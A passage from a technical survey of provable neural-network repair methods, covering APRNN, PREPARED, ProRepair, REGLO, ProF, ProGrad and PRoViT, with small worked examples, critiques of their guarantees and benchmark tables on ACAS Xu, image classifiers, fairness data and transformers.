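The amount of computation therefore depends heavily on the shape of the region. Tao and colleagues repaired a digit classifier on five regions of 784-pixel images in 59 seconds. Each region had only seven corners, which were copies of a foggy 8 rotated by different angles. When they let 16 pixels of an image vary independently, the region had 65,536 corners and the repair took 3.7 hours. Letting all the pixels vary would give 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

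ACAS Xu has five inputs, few enough for APRNN to cover whole properties. Tao and colleagues took the network with the property 8 fault and required it to satisfy all five properties that apply to it. They divided the specified regions into 27,600 simplices, five-dimensional shapes with 6 corners each, compared with 32 for a box. APRNN repaired the network in 102 seconds. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of the same fault had covered only ten planes. Tao and colleagues do not report how often their repair changed advice that was already safe.

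APRNN also accepts some activation functions that are only partly linear. Hardswish, for example, is linear below −3 and above 3 and curved in between, so APRNN pushes every unit onto one of the two linear parts. This can make the network much less accurate on other inputs. Correcting 100 foggy digits in a Hardswish network lowered its accuracy on clean digits by 25 percentage points, compared with about one point in a similar test on a ReLU network of the same size.

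### PREPARED: bounds that are linear in the new weights

A method that used bounds instead of corners could handle boxes with many inputs, but ordinary bound propagation requires known weights. If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, a verifier typically bounds its output from above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). During repair, l and u depend on the unknown weights, so the bound is not linear in those weights.

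In 2024, Tao and Thakur presented a method called PREPARED in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*. It builds bounds one layer at a time.

**The first changed layer.** Each input x to this layer lies between known limits l and u. Whatever the weight w turns out to be, the largest value of w·x is either w·l or w·u. PREPARED adds a variable v for the upper bound and requires

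v ≥ w·l and v ≥ w·u.

Both constraints are linear in w. The value of v may be above the true maximum but never below it, so v is a valid upper bound. Lower bounds work the same way with the inequalities reversed. Summing the bounds for all the inputs and adding the bias gives bounds on the value a unit receives.

**The ReLU.** If z is an upper bound on the value received, an upper bound h on the output has to satisfy

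h ≥ z and h ≥ 0.

These constraints are exact, because the smallest h that satisfies them is ReLU(z). The lower bound can be at most the larger of z′ and 0, where z′ is the lower bound on the ReLU's input, but this condition cannot be written as linear constraints. PREPARED instead uses s·z′, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that it fixes in advance. This is exact if s = 1 when z′ is positive, or s = 0 when z′ is negative.

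In later layers, the bounds on the inputs are themselves variables, so PREPARED keeps the weights fixed and changes only the biases. For an upper bound on the result, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound.

The last step is to require that the output bounds lie within the specification and to minimise the change in the parameters. Solving a single linear program then gives both the new weights and a proof that they satisfy the specification.

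### One ReLU with numbers

Take unit b of the small network alone, written as b = ReLU(w·x + c) with w = 1 and c = −1. For x from 0.5 to 1.5, its output reaches 0.5. Suppose it must stay at or below 0.2. The constraints are

v ≥ 0.5w, v ≥ 1.5w, h ≥ v + c, h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0.2.

The smallest total change lowers w to 0.8 and leaves c at −1. Then v = 1.2 and h = 0.2, which proves that ReLU(0.8x − 1) is at most 0.2 for every x in the interval. Changing the bias instead would have meant lowering it by 0.3.

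For one unit, this is the smallest possible repair. With two units, the bounds treat a and b as if they varied separately, so if y = b − a must stay between −0.8 and −0.4, the widths of their ranges can add up to at most 0.4. With s = 1 for a and s = 0 for b, the best change to the first layer and the biases is the 1.133 repair that APRNN found with b off. PREPARED cannot find the 0.5 repair, in which a and b both rise by 1 across the region and the rises cancel out in y.

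Loose bounds can also prevent PREPARED from finding any repair, even when one exists. If only the two output weights may change, reducing the magnitude of the weight on a from 1 to 0.8 is enough, as shown earlier. But PREPARED's linear program has no solution in this case, because the bounds on a alone are too far apart.

In a large network, the user chooses the first layer to change. A verifier's bound propagation computes fixed limits on the values entering that layer, so the linear program needs to include only that layer and the ones after it. The program's size is polynomial in the size of those layers and does not depend on the number of corners. If the specification allows a choice, such as between two pieces of advice, PREPARED needs a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The polynomial-time guarantee does not cover mixed-integer programs.

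### From competition benchmarks to mantle flow

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 12 of the 15 benchmarks in the 2022 verification competition. It repaired all 423 cases in which a network violated a property, taking at most 45 seconds for each. For comparison, they built loops that alternate another repair method with a verifier and gave each loop ten minutes per case. The loop with DL2, which adds the property to the training loss, repaired 185 cases, and the loop with APRNN repaired 117. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases, compared with 45 for DL2 and 48 for APRNN within an hour.

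The time limit explains part of this gap. The DL2 loop repaired none of the 47 ACAS Xu cases in ten minutes, but with an hour it repaired 38 of 42 ACAS Xu networks for all their properties. A more serious limitation is that Tao and Thakur could not measure accuracy, because the benchmarks do not include the necessary data. A network that gives the same acceptable answer for every input would satisfy many of these specifications.

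They did measure accuracy on two image classifiers, with 17.2 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 51.9 million for TinyImageNet. Each network had to classify 50 foggy images correctly under any small change to their pixels. They also repaired a 12-layer BERT model, a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, so that small changes to the numbers representing a sentence would not change the model's answer. SABR in the table is a training method designed for provable robustness.

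| Task | Method | Inputs proved robust | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original network | 0 of 50 | 79.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 75.3% | 88 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DL2 loop | 50 of 50 | 73.6% | 4,780 s |
| CIFAR-10 | SABR loop | 50 of 50 | 57.1% | 38 s |
| TinyImageNet | Original network | 0 of 50 | 28.9% | – |
| TinyImageNet | PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 28.2% | 663 s |
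| TinyImageNet | DL2 loop | 47 of 50 | 22.8% | 4 hours (limit) |
| TinyImageNet | SABR loop | 50 of 50 | 20.2% | 230 s |
| BERT, smaller changes | Original network | 60 of 66 | 84.1% | – |
| BERT, smaller changes | PREPARED | 66 of 66 | 83.5% | 981 s |
| BERT, smaller changes | DL2 loop | 52 of 66 | 83.0% | 12,108 s |
| BERT, larger changes | Original network | 24 of 26 | 84.1% | – |
| BERT, larger changes | PREPARED | 26 of 26 | 82.4% | 326 s |
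| BERT, larger changes | DL2 loop | 23 of 26 | 79.7% | 5,610 s |

PREPARED kept the most accuracy in every task, but its repairs lowered the share of ordinary test images on which the network is provably robust by about four percentage points on both image tasks. The BERT tasks were easier than they look, because only six sentences in one and two in the other lacked a proof before the repair. Tao and Thakur chose the sentences from those that the verifier could handle.

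All of PREPARED's repairs in the table changed only the last layer. Repairs to as many as the last five layers of the image classifiers and the last three of BERT were also tried, but changing the last layer alone gave the best result. No ReLU follows that layer, so these results do not test the ReLU bounds.

A model of flow in the Earth's mantle is a better test of changing several layers, since its repair changed the last three. The model predicts velocity, viscosity and density on a grid of 31 × 31 points. The flow must conserve mass, and nothing may cross the outer boundary. Tao and Thakur first trained the network normally, then used PREPARED to enforce both requirements on every weighted average of the training inputs. On test data, the error in mass conservation fell from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹², the same as in the simulation that produced the data. The boundary error fell from 0.59 to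 0.0000002. The repair also raised the prediction error from 0.26% to 0.50%.

### ProRepair: a box as the target

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, return to training but leave the last layers unchanged. Their tool, ProRepair, splits the network at a late hidden layer, whose values are called features. The early part turns an input into features, and the late part turns the features into an answer. ProRepair trains the early part, aiming to move the features of each faulty input into the preimage, the set of all features from which the late part produces an acceptable answer.

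The preimage is usually too complicated to compute, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it:

1. Draw a box around the features of the faulty input, allowing each feature to vary by a radius r.
2. Use bound propagation on the late part of the network. For each requirement, this gives a linear function of the features that is never higher than the true margin anywhere in the box. If these functions are at least zero throughout the box, the whole box is in the preimage and the search ends.
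3. Otherwise, add up the functions for the requirements that are still unproved, move the centre to the point of the box where the sum is highest, and go back to step 2.

In the small network, the features are a and b, and the late part computes y = b − a. At x = 1.5, the features are (1.5, 0.5) and y = −1, which is below the limit of −0.8. With r = 0.1, y ranges from −1.2 to −0.8 in the first box. The box's centre moves to (1.4, 0.6) and then to (1.3, 0.7). In the last box, y ranges from −0.8 to −0.4, so every point is acceptable.

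ProRepair then trains the early part to reduce the straight-line distance between the input's features and the centre of the box. Once this distance is at most r, the features are in the box and the answer must be acceptable. In the example, the distance has to fall from 0.28 to 0.1. If training instead reduced the distance to the nearest point of the box, it could stall just outside, because that distance shrinks to zero as the features approach the edge.

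### Splitting properties that are too hard

ProRepair repairs a whole region of inputs in a loop. It computes bounds for the full network over the region and uses them to pick the input that looks worst. If the network violates the specification there, ProRepair trains on that input as described above. It then halves every region where the bounds do not yet prove the specification. To choose where to cut, it multiplies each input dimension's range by that dimension's estimated influence on the unproved requirements, and cuts along the dimension with the largest product.

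The loop ends when the bounds prove that the specification holds on every piece, so any network it returns meets the specification. If the number of pieces exceeds 10,000, ProRepair stops without a repair. The loop resembles SpecRepair's and adds the region splitting that ART introduced.

Ma and colleagues used ProRepair on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, with a second, complete verifier to settle hard pieces. ProRepair repaired all 36 in an average of 4.4 seconds, using 150 pieces. When they chose cuts by range alone, it repaired 34 and needed 358 pieces on average.

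Unlike the tests of SpecRepair and ART, those by Ma and colleagues did not measure how much the networks' other advice changed. This omission matters because their appendix states property 2 more strongly than Katz and colleagues did. The original required only that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score, but Ma and colleagues require it to have the best, so a network that meets their version gives that advice throughout the region.

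Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on CIFAR-10 images, letting a number of pixel values in an image vary by up to 2/255. ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts with 20 varying values and in 41 of 50 with 160, whereas APRNN could handle at most 9 varying values on this network. ProRepair's results depend on the verifier, however. When Ma and colleagues replaced its bound propagation with a simpler kind that passes only intervals from layer to layer, none of the repairs with 160 values succeeded.

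ProRepair also succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit could vary, but each pixel could change by only 0.001, a hundredth of the change allowed in the tests with fewer pixels.

ProRepair can also repair a network on a list of individual inputs. Ma and colleagues gave it 50 images with a backdoor trigger for each of 24 attacked networks. It corrected the classification of all 50 images in at most 2.3 seconds per network. On average, the repaired networks classified 73% of other triggered images correctly and lost 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

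### Early layers or late ones?

Ma and colleagues argue that changing the late layers is harmful because it moves the preimages of all the classes, including those of inputs that were already correct. In one backdoor test, APRNN lowered accuracy by about 40 points and ProRepair by 1.5. But the two tools differ in more than the layers they change, since APRNN also forces units to stay on or off and ProRepair does not. PREPARED's last-layer repairs lowered accuracy by only 4 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 1 on TinyImageNet, though for a different task. Ma and colleagues did not test PREPARED, so whether changing the late layers is harmful in itself is still an open question.

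### What it means when no repair is found

All three methods are sound, but none is complete, and failure means something different for each.

If APRNN's linear program has no solution, no change to the chosen parameters can meet the specification with the required units on and off. A different reference point, a different layer or smaller regions may still work. For example, APRNN failed on the network with the property 8 fault when Ma and colleagues cut the region into more than 500 pieces and enforced the stronger version of property 2. Tao and colleagues had repaired the same network for five properties, including property 2, with 27,600 pieces.

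A failure of PREPARED shows only that its bounds cannot verify any network within reach. One of those networks may still meet the specification, because the bounds can rule out networks that do, as in the example with two output weights. Dividing the region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds and may make a proof possible.

ProRepair fails only when it runs out of attempts in the search for a box, in training or in splitting. As with other retraining loops, its failure does not show whether a repair exists, even among changes to the layers it was training.

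The methods also differ in what they guarantee about the size of the change. Each of APRNN's linear programs finds the smallest change that satisfies its constraints, but solving a series of them may not give the smallest change overall. PREPARED finds the smallest change that its bounds can prove correct. ProRepair has no such guarantee, because nothing in its training objective keeps the weights close to their old values.

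## Robustness, fairness and gradient limits over a whole input region, from 2024

The provable methods described so far need to know in advance which outputs are acceptable for each input. Two common requirements do not fit this form because they compare inputs with each other:

- Global robustness requires any two inputs at most δ apart to have outputs at most ε apart.
- Individual fairness requires two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as age, to receive the same class, or scores at most ε apart.

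Trained networks often fail the fairness requirement. Zhang and Sun (2025) report in *Correct-By-Construction* that the verifier from *Fairify* (2022) found counterexamples for 19 of 25 commonly used classifiers and reached no verdict on the other six.

Repairing a network is harder when the specification compares pairs of inputs, because the acceptable outputs for one input depend on the network's output for the other, and a weight change changes both. Verifiers such as *CertiFair* (2022) check pairs using two copies of the network. A repair method for single inputs can't simply use this doubled network, because it would have to make the same change in both copies.

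As explained earlier, requiring every pair of nearby inputs to get the same class would force a single class on the whole domain. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid this by requiring the same class only when the network assigns its chosen class a probability above a threshold κ at one of the inputs. Nearby inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can therefore get different classes if this probability is at most κ at both. The repair method described next limits the change in the scores instead.

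### A steep point between every violating pair

*REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the first provable repair method for properties of this kind. The method relies on the theorem that if two inputs at most δ apart have outputs more than ε apart, then the gradient is larger than ε/δ at some point on the straight line between them. The gradient here means the fastest rate at which the output changes at a point, in any direction.

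To prove this, suppose the gradient is at most ε/δ everywhere on the line. Moving along the line through one linear region changes the output by at most ε/δ times the distance covered in that region. The output is continuous across region boundaries and the distances add up to at most δ, so the output changes by at most ε in total. This contradicts the assumption that the pair violates the limit.

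The theorem replaces a search over pairs of inputs with a search for single inputs where the gradient is steep. In a ReLU network, the gradient is the same throughout a linear region, so each region needs checking only once. But a steep region doesn't always contain a violation. If the slope is 100 and the region is 0.001 wide, the output changes by only 0.1 across it. For individual fairness, only the gradient with respect to the sensitive attribute matters.

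### Finding the steep regions and flattening them

REGLO uses a mixed-integer program to search for steep regions. The program has a variable for each hidden unit that is 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on. The solver returns the region with the largest gradient. REGLO records it, adds a constraint that excludes its on-off pattern, and solves again. The search ends when no remaining region has a gradient above ε/δ.

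Finding the steepest region is NP-hard, so for large networks Fu and colleagues sample random inputs, though this can miss steep regions. Whenever they find an input where the network is steep, they mark everything within δ/2 of it for repair.

The repair changes only the output layer's weights, θ, which leaves the linear regions where they are. Let Δz be the difference between the last hidden layer's values at the two inputs. The output bias cancels, so the outputs differ by θ·Δz. Bound propagation on the doubled network encloses Δz for every pair with an input in a recorded region. REGLO then solves

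minimise ‖Δθ‖ subject to ‖(θ + Δθ)·Δz‖ ≤ ε for every Δz within the bounds.

This problem is convex, meaning that if two weight changes satisfy the constraints, so does any average of the two. A local minimum is therefore also global. If ‖Δθ‖ is the total change or the largest single change, duality, which REASSURE also uses, turns the problem into a linear program. The result is the smallest change that can be proved correct with the bounds, so loose bounds lead to larger changes than necessary.

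Suppose that any two inputs of the small network at most 0.5 apart must have outputs at most 0.2 apart. As before, y = q·b − p·a with p = q = 1. The slope limit is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The slope is −1 for x from 0 to 1 and zero from 1 to 2, so the search records the left-hand region. The program then covers every pair with one input in that region and the other at most 0.5 away:

- Pairs inside the region require p to be at most 0.4.
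- The pair 1 and 1.5 requires q − p to be at most 0.4.

The smallest change sets p = 0.4 and q = 0.8, a total change of 0.8. The slopes are then −0.4 and 0.4, and a new search finds no slope steeper than the limit.

The repaired network meets the specification, but its output now rises from −0.4 to 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. Before the repair, the output never rose as x increased.

In a larger network, flattening some regions can make others too steep. REGLO therefore searches again after each repair and solves for the old and new regions together. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so this loop must end if the search is exhaustive.

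### What the theorems guarantee

Fu and colleagues limit the side effects of a single round of repair. A pair outside the recorded regions, whose outputs differed by at most ε before, will differ by at most

ε + 2L·‖Δθ‖·‖X‖

afterwards, where L is the steepest rate at which the last hidden layer's values can change and ‖X‖ is the size of the largest input. The reasoning is that each of the two outputs moves by at most L·‖Δθ‖·‖X‖. This assumes that the hidden values are zero when the input is zero, which isn't always true in a network with biases.

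The bound can also be very loose. In the small network, ‖Δθ‖ is about 0.63, L is about 1.41 and ‖X‖ is 2, measured in Euclidean distance. The formula gives about 3.8, although the original network's outputs never differ by more than 1.

They also prove that REGLO is complete, meaning that the convex program always has a solution. The proof sets Δθ = −θ, which makes all the output weights zero. The network then gives every input the same output, so it is perfectly robust and fair. Zhang and Sun use the same observation to show that fair networks exist. Completeness therefore guarantees very little here, since the repaired network may be useless. REGLO minimises the weight change to try to avoid this outcome, but it does not guarantee accuracy.

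The soundness proof for the exhaustive search appears to have a gap. The convex program covers only pairs with at least one input in a recorded region, but a violating pair can have one input on each side of a thin region. Take δ = ε = 1, and a network with one input whose output is level except on three adjoining stretches:

- It rises with slope 0.5 over a length of 0.5.
- It rises by 0.75 over a length of 0.01.
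- It rises with slope 0.5 over another length of 0.5.

Only the short middle stretch exceeds the slope limit of 1. From any point in it, the output changes by at most 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 within a distance of 1, so the program makes no change. But two inputs 1 apart, on opposite sides of the stretch, have outputs that differ by about 1.245. Extending every recorded region by δ/2, as the sampling version does, would fix this, because the steep point is always within δ/2 of one of the two inputs.

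### How close REGLO came to its targets

Fu and colleagues tested REGLO on German Credit, a data set for predicting whether a borrower is a good risk, with age as the sensitive attribute. They also tested a traffic-sign classifier that should be robust to image changes of up to 1/255. For each sign class, the specified region was a box of typical pixel values from that class. The table gives an upper bound on the largest output difference, from a verifier, and a lower bound, from an attack.

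| Task | Target ε | Verifier's bound before | Verifier's bound after | Found by attack after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, all ages | 0.01 | 12.5 | 0.29 | 0.028 | 76.6% to 75.6% |
| Credit, ages 25 to 54 | 0.01 | 6.46 | 0.039 | 0.0053 | 76.6% to 69.3% |
| Traffic signs, class 0 | 0.5 | 232.3 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 98.1% to 97.4% |
| Traffic signs, class 20 | 0.5 | 240.2 | 2.3 | 0.08 | 98.1% to 90.9% |
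| Traffic signs, class 40 | 0.5 | 246.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 98.1% to 96.0% |

The bounds fell by 97% or more, but none reached its target, so none of these networks is proved to meet its specification. The soundness theorem doesn't apply to them, because the tests repaired only 30 randomly chosen areas. The credit network for all ages violates its specification, since the attack found a difference of 0.028. That is hard to reconcile with the reported 0.0% share of violating pairs, unless the share was rounded down.

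REGLO was still far more effective than fine-tuning the network on violating pairs, which reduced the verifier's bound for all ages only to 9.0 and lowered accuracy to 68.3%.

About 70% of the people in the German Credit data are good risks, so a network that approves everyone is about 70% accurate. The repair for ages 25 to 54 lowered the network's accuracy to this level.

REGLO met its targets on three small security classifiers, which have 7 to 25 inputs each. One detects cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. REGLO was compared with VGRP, which alternates training with verification.

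| Task | REGLO, time | VGRP, time | REGLO, accuracy | VGRP, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | 3.11 s | 138.9 min | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Twitter spam accounts | 3.5 min | Stopped after 24 h | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Twitter spam links | 8.7 min | 129.5 min | 98.6% | 96.5% |

VGRP trains a classifier that resembles a set of decision trees, so part of the difference in accuracy comes from the type of model. Accuracy also doesn't show how often a classifier wrongly flags legitimate accounts as spam. REGLO's network did so for 9.2% of them, compared with 2.3% for VGRP's unfinished classifier.

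### Fairness for a hundred people

ProF, the fairness repair tool that Ma and colleagues presented in 2026, has a narrower goal. It takes 100 people from the training data and groups each with everyone who differs from them only in the sensitive attribute. The network must give everyone in a group the same class, but ProF doesn't specify which one.

ProF repairs a network in two steps. The first trains all the layers before the last one, using interval bounds on the features, which are the last hidden layer's values. The loss is the total width of these intervals relative to their original width, plus the ordinary training loss on a few hundred examples. Narrow intervals mean that the sensitive attribute has little effect on the features. This step gives no guarantee, because it stops after 200 rounds whatever the result.

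ProF's second step changes the last layer. A positive output means one class and a negative output the other, so for each group either the output's lower bound must be at least zero or its upper bound must be below zero. Like PREPARED, ProF makes this choice with a mixed-integer program, which has a 0-or-1 variable for each group and finds the smallest total change. As with REGLO, setting the weights to zero always satisfies the constraints.

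An example from the paper shows why the type of bound matters. The output is

y = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

where the sensitive attribute x₁ runs from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. At (4, 0) the output is 0.2, but at (8, 1) it is −0.6, so the classes differ. Each ReLU can reach 14, and plain intervals allow both to do so at once, for a sum of 28. In fact, their sum never exceeds 16. ProF uses bounds that are linear functions of x₁ and x₂, which limit the sum to 19.6. Making y non-negative throughout takes a total weight change of 0.129 with plain intervals, 0.098 with ProF's bounds and 0.075 with exact values. ProF uses duality to keep the program linear in the new weights.

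Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four data sets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, with sex, race or age as the sensitive attribute. The table gives averages over nine combinations. An input counts as unfair if changing the sensitive attribute can change the class. Flipping fine-tunes the network on copies of the data with the attribute changed, and GRFT trains it to give similar outputs to known unfair pairs.

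| Method | Unfair among the 100 repair inputs | Unfair in the whole data set | Unfair among 100,000 random inputs | Accuracy lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2% | 10.6% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Flipping | 3.6% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 1.8 points | About 1 s |
| CARE | 3.3% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.4 points | 244 s |
| GRFT | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 3.3 points | About 1 s |
| ProF | 0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 2.3 points | 18 s |

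Only the zero in the last row is proved. The paper's headline figures are 95.93% on full data sets and 93.16% on the input space. These are relative reductions in the measured share of unfair inputs, from 10.56% to 0.43% and from 4.79% to 0.33% respectively, not the share of the input space for which ProF proved fairness.

Random inputs are also a mild test. Four tools that search for unfair inputs found, on average, 5% to 16% as many in the repaired networks as in the originals. The results varied widely, and for race in the income data, one tool still found 74% as many as in the original.

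On German Credit, none of the tests found an unfair input after ProF's repair. But accuracy was 69.7% whether the protected attribute was sex or age, so these networks may be approving almost everyone.

ProF can also treat people as similar when another attribute differs slightly, such as when their weekly working hours differ by at most one. With such definitions, the share of unfair inputs in the data fell from 6.7% to 0.5% on average. These definitions don't force everyone into a single class, because ProF considers only the neighbourhoods of chosen people.

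### Hiding the attribute

When only the sensitive attribute may differ, say age, a much simpler repair is to feed the network the same fixed age for everyone. Its output then cannot depend on age, which proves fairness over the whole domain. The REGLO and ProF evaluations don't include this baseline, so it is unclear whether their repairs keep more accuracy. Other attributes may still reveal a person's age, but individual fairness as defined here doesn't rule that out either. Fixing the age isn't enough for definitions that also allow small differences in other attributes.

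Zhang and Sun propose training a fair network from the start. They begin with weights close to zero, for which Fairify can prove fairness over the whole domain, and then train on data in which they randomly replace some of the sensitive values. On six data sets, changing the sensitive attribute never changed the class of a test input. Accuracy on the income data was 83.2%, within 0.1 points of ordinary training, but on the reoffending data it was 67.8%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary training. Their argument that training preserves fairness relies on an approximation for small steps and on averages over the random replacements, so it is weaker than a verifier's proof for the finished network.

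### Gradient limits at chosen inputs

Every violating pair has a steep point between its inputs, so another possible approach is to limit the gradient directly. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) does this for a finite list of inputs. Its tool, ProGrad, accepts any linear constraints on the gradient at each one.

The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of matrices. With two hidden layers it is

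W₃·D₂·W₂·D₁·W₁,

where the W matrices contain the weights and each D matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. This product is not linear in the weights, and the D matrices can change with them. ProGrad avoids both problems in the same way as APRNN, by changing the weights of only one layer and fixing every unit's on-off state at each listed input. A linear program can then find the smallest change in polynomial time. ProGrad is sound, but it can miss repairs that need a unit to switch on or off.

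Tao and Thakur used ProGrad mainly on explanations that use gradients to score how much each part of the input contributed to a network's answer. Grad-CAM scores areas of an image, and Integrated Gradients scores words by averaging the gradient at points between a blank input and the real one.

For two image classifiers, the explanation for a noisy, misclassified photograph had to match that of the clean original. For two small language models that classify film reviews, explanations for misclassified sentences had to match those of a larger model. The table shows the share of image areas or word pieces whose scores were within the allowed tolerance.

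| Model | Repair set | Before | Best fine-tuning | ProGrad | Accuracy with ProGrad | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 1,000 images | 30.9% | 34.3% | 100% | 78.3% to 77.4% | 3 h 51 min |
| ResNet50 | 1,000 images | 31.2% | 31.7% | 100% | 76.1% to 74.3% | 3 h 37 min |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 200 sentences | 38.2% | 67.1% | 100% | 60.6% to 59.6% | 10 min |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 200 sentences | 35.7% | 37.8% | 100% | 85.9% to 88.1% | 32 min |

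These models are much larger than REGLO's, but ProGrad changed only their last layer, which has no on-off states to account for. The effect on other inputs was modest. On 4,000 similar images with different noise levels and twice the tolerance, the share for ResNet152 rose from 33.0% to 42.4%.

A matching explanation also doesn't show that the network now reasons as intended. The constraints apply to the explanation and don't require the network to give the right answer. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use the same technique to tamper with a network's explanations.

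### From points to a region

A gradient limit that holds throughout a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, rules out every violating pair in it. A limit enforced only at chosen points can leave violating pairs. Suppose ProGrad has to keep the small network's slope between −0.4 and 0.4 at x = 0.5 by changing the first layer. The smallest repair lowers the weight of a from 1 to 0.4. This makes the slope −0.4 throughout the linear region from x = 0 to x = 1, but it also changes the slope between x = 1 and x = 2 from 0 to 0.6, which breaks the limit where the network used to satisfy it. In a large network, the linear region around an input is usually tiny, so the limit may hold only very close to that input.

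In another test, Tao and Thakur trained a network with one input to imitate a known curve for x from 0 to 3π. The network's slope had to stay between −x and x. After ordinary training, the slope broke these limits at 4.3% of 2,048 sample points. ProGrad removed all the violations in 10 seconds and also reduced the prediction error. The proof covers the 2,048 points but not the gaps between them, which are about 0.005 wide.

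This network uses the smooth activation function tanh, so its slope can change only at a limited rate. Slightly stricter limits at the sample points could therefore ensure that the original limits hold between them, like the margins in the repair of barrier certificates on a grid. This wouldn't work for a ReLU network, whose slope can jump at any boundary between linear regions.

Tao and Thakur suggest extending ProGrad to polytopes with the ideas behind APRNN and PREPARED. APRNN's approach would put the whole polytope in one linear region, so a gradient constraint at a single point would cover all of it. But the network would then have to be linear on the polytope, a severe restriction if the polytope is the whole input domain.

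## Repairing transformer classifiers, from 2024

Repair methods that cover whole regions, such as APRNN, require networks made of linear pieces, which transformers are not. A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors, one for each word piece or image patch, and passes the sequence through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. In a classifier, a final linear layer turns the result into a score for each class.

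### How attention blocks the earlier methods

An attention layer multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query and another's key determines how much the first position draws on the second. For all positions at once, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

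The query and the key both depend on the input, so their product is not even piecewise linear in the input. For example, if an input x between 0 and 1 produces the query x and the key 1 − x, the score x(1 − x) is zero at both ends of the interval but 0.25 in the middle, so checking the ends is no longer enough. The output is not linear in the layer's weights either. If only the query weights change, the scores for a fixed input change linearly, but softmax then makes the output nonlinear.

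Bound propagation can still handle attention, though the bounds are loose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. It bounds each product between two planes. When a query q and a key k both lie between 0 and 1, the upper plane is q. In the example, where q = x and k = 1 − x, this plane allows a score of 1 at x = 1, but the true score there is 0. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, add k as a second upper plane and let the verifier use any weighted average of the two. The plain average, (q + k)/2, limits the score to 0.5 for every x.

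On six-layer text classifiers, this proved robustness against changes up to 3.6 times as large. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage, and their tests let only one word of a sentence vary. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the tightest possible bounds on softmax when each score is limited separately, and tested them on models for small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

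A method that repairs an inner layer over a region would need bounds that also stay linear in the unknown weights. PREPARED avoided this difficulty in its robustness repairs of BERT by changing only the last layer.

### PRoViT: the last layer of a vision transformer

For a fixed image, the values that reach the last layer are constants, however complex the earlier layers. The linear program for output layers therefore still works, and the remaining obstacle is its size. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 1,000 classes, passes 768 values to its last layer, which has 769,000 weights and biases. Correcting 700 images requires comparing the right label with each of the 999 others for every image, or 699,300 comparisons in total. Nawas, Tao and Thakur found in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (2024) that the solver ran out of memory beyond 700 images.

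Their tool, PRoViT, changes only the weights and biases of labels that occur in the repair set. For each image, it requires the right label's new score to be higher than

- the new score of every other label in the repair set, and
- the highest score that any label had before the repair.

Labels outside the repair set keep their old scores, so the second condition covers them. The 700 images have 14 different labels, which leaves 10,766 unknowns and 9,800 constraints. The solver took 261 seconds, compared with almost eight hours for the full program, and the two repairs had nearly the same effect on other images.

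The second condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose an image of a traffic light scores 3 for "traffic light", 5 for "street sign" and 4 for "bus", and only the first two labels are in the repair set. Lowering "street sign" to 4 and raising "traffic light" to 4.5 would correct the image, but PRoViT requires "traffic light" to score above 5. PRoViT is therefore sound but not complete, and can fail where the full program would find a repair.

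PRoViT has two other variants. One fine-tunes the last layer until the model classifies every listed image correctly, which may never happen. The other runs one round of fine-tuning, then uses the linear program if any images are still misclassified.

Nawas and colleagues tested all three on photographs with added fog, frost, snow or brightness. For each label, they made 500 repair images from five photographs by varying the type and severity of the weather and rotating the result. They measured drawdown on ordinary photographs and generalization on weather-altered versions of 45 other photographs per label. The table shows results for ViT-L/32, which classified 16% to 21% of the repair images correctly before repair.

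| Repair set | Method | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 images, 4 labels | Fine-tuning all layers | 76.80% | 24.70% | 142 min |
| 2,000 images, 4 labels | PRoViT, linear program | 0.01% | 43.82% | 7 min |
| 2,000 images, 4 labels | PRoViT, fine-tuning | 0.22% | 53.40% | 9 min |
| 2,000 images, 4 labels | PRoViT, both | 0.08% | 49.07% | 9 min |
| 10,000 images, 20 labels | Fine-tuning all layers | – | – | Stopped after 333 min |
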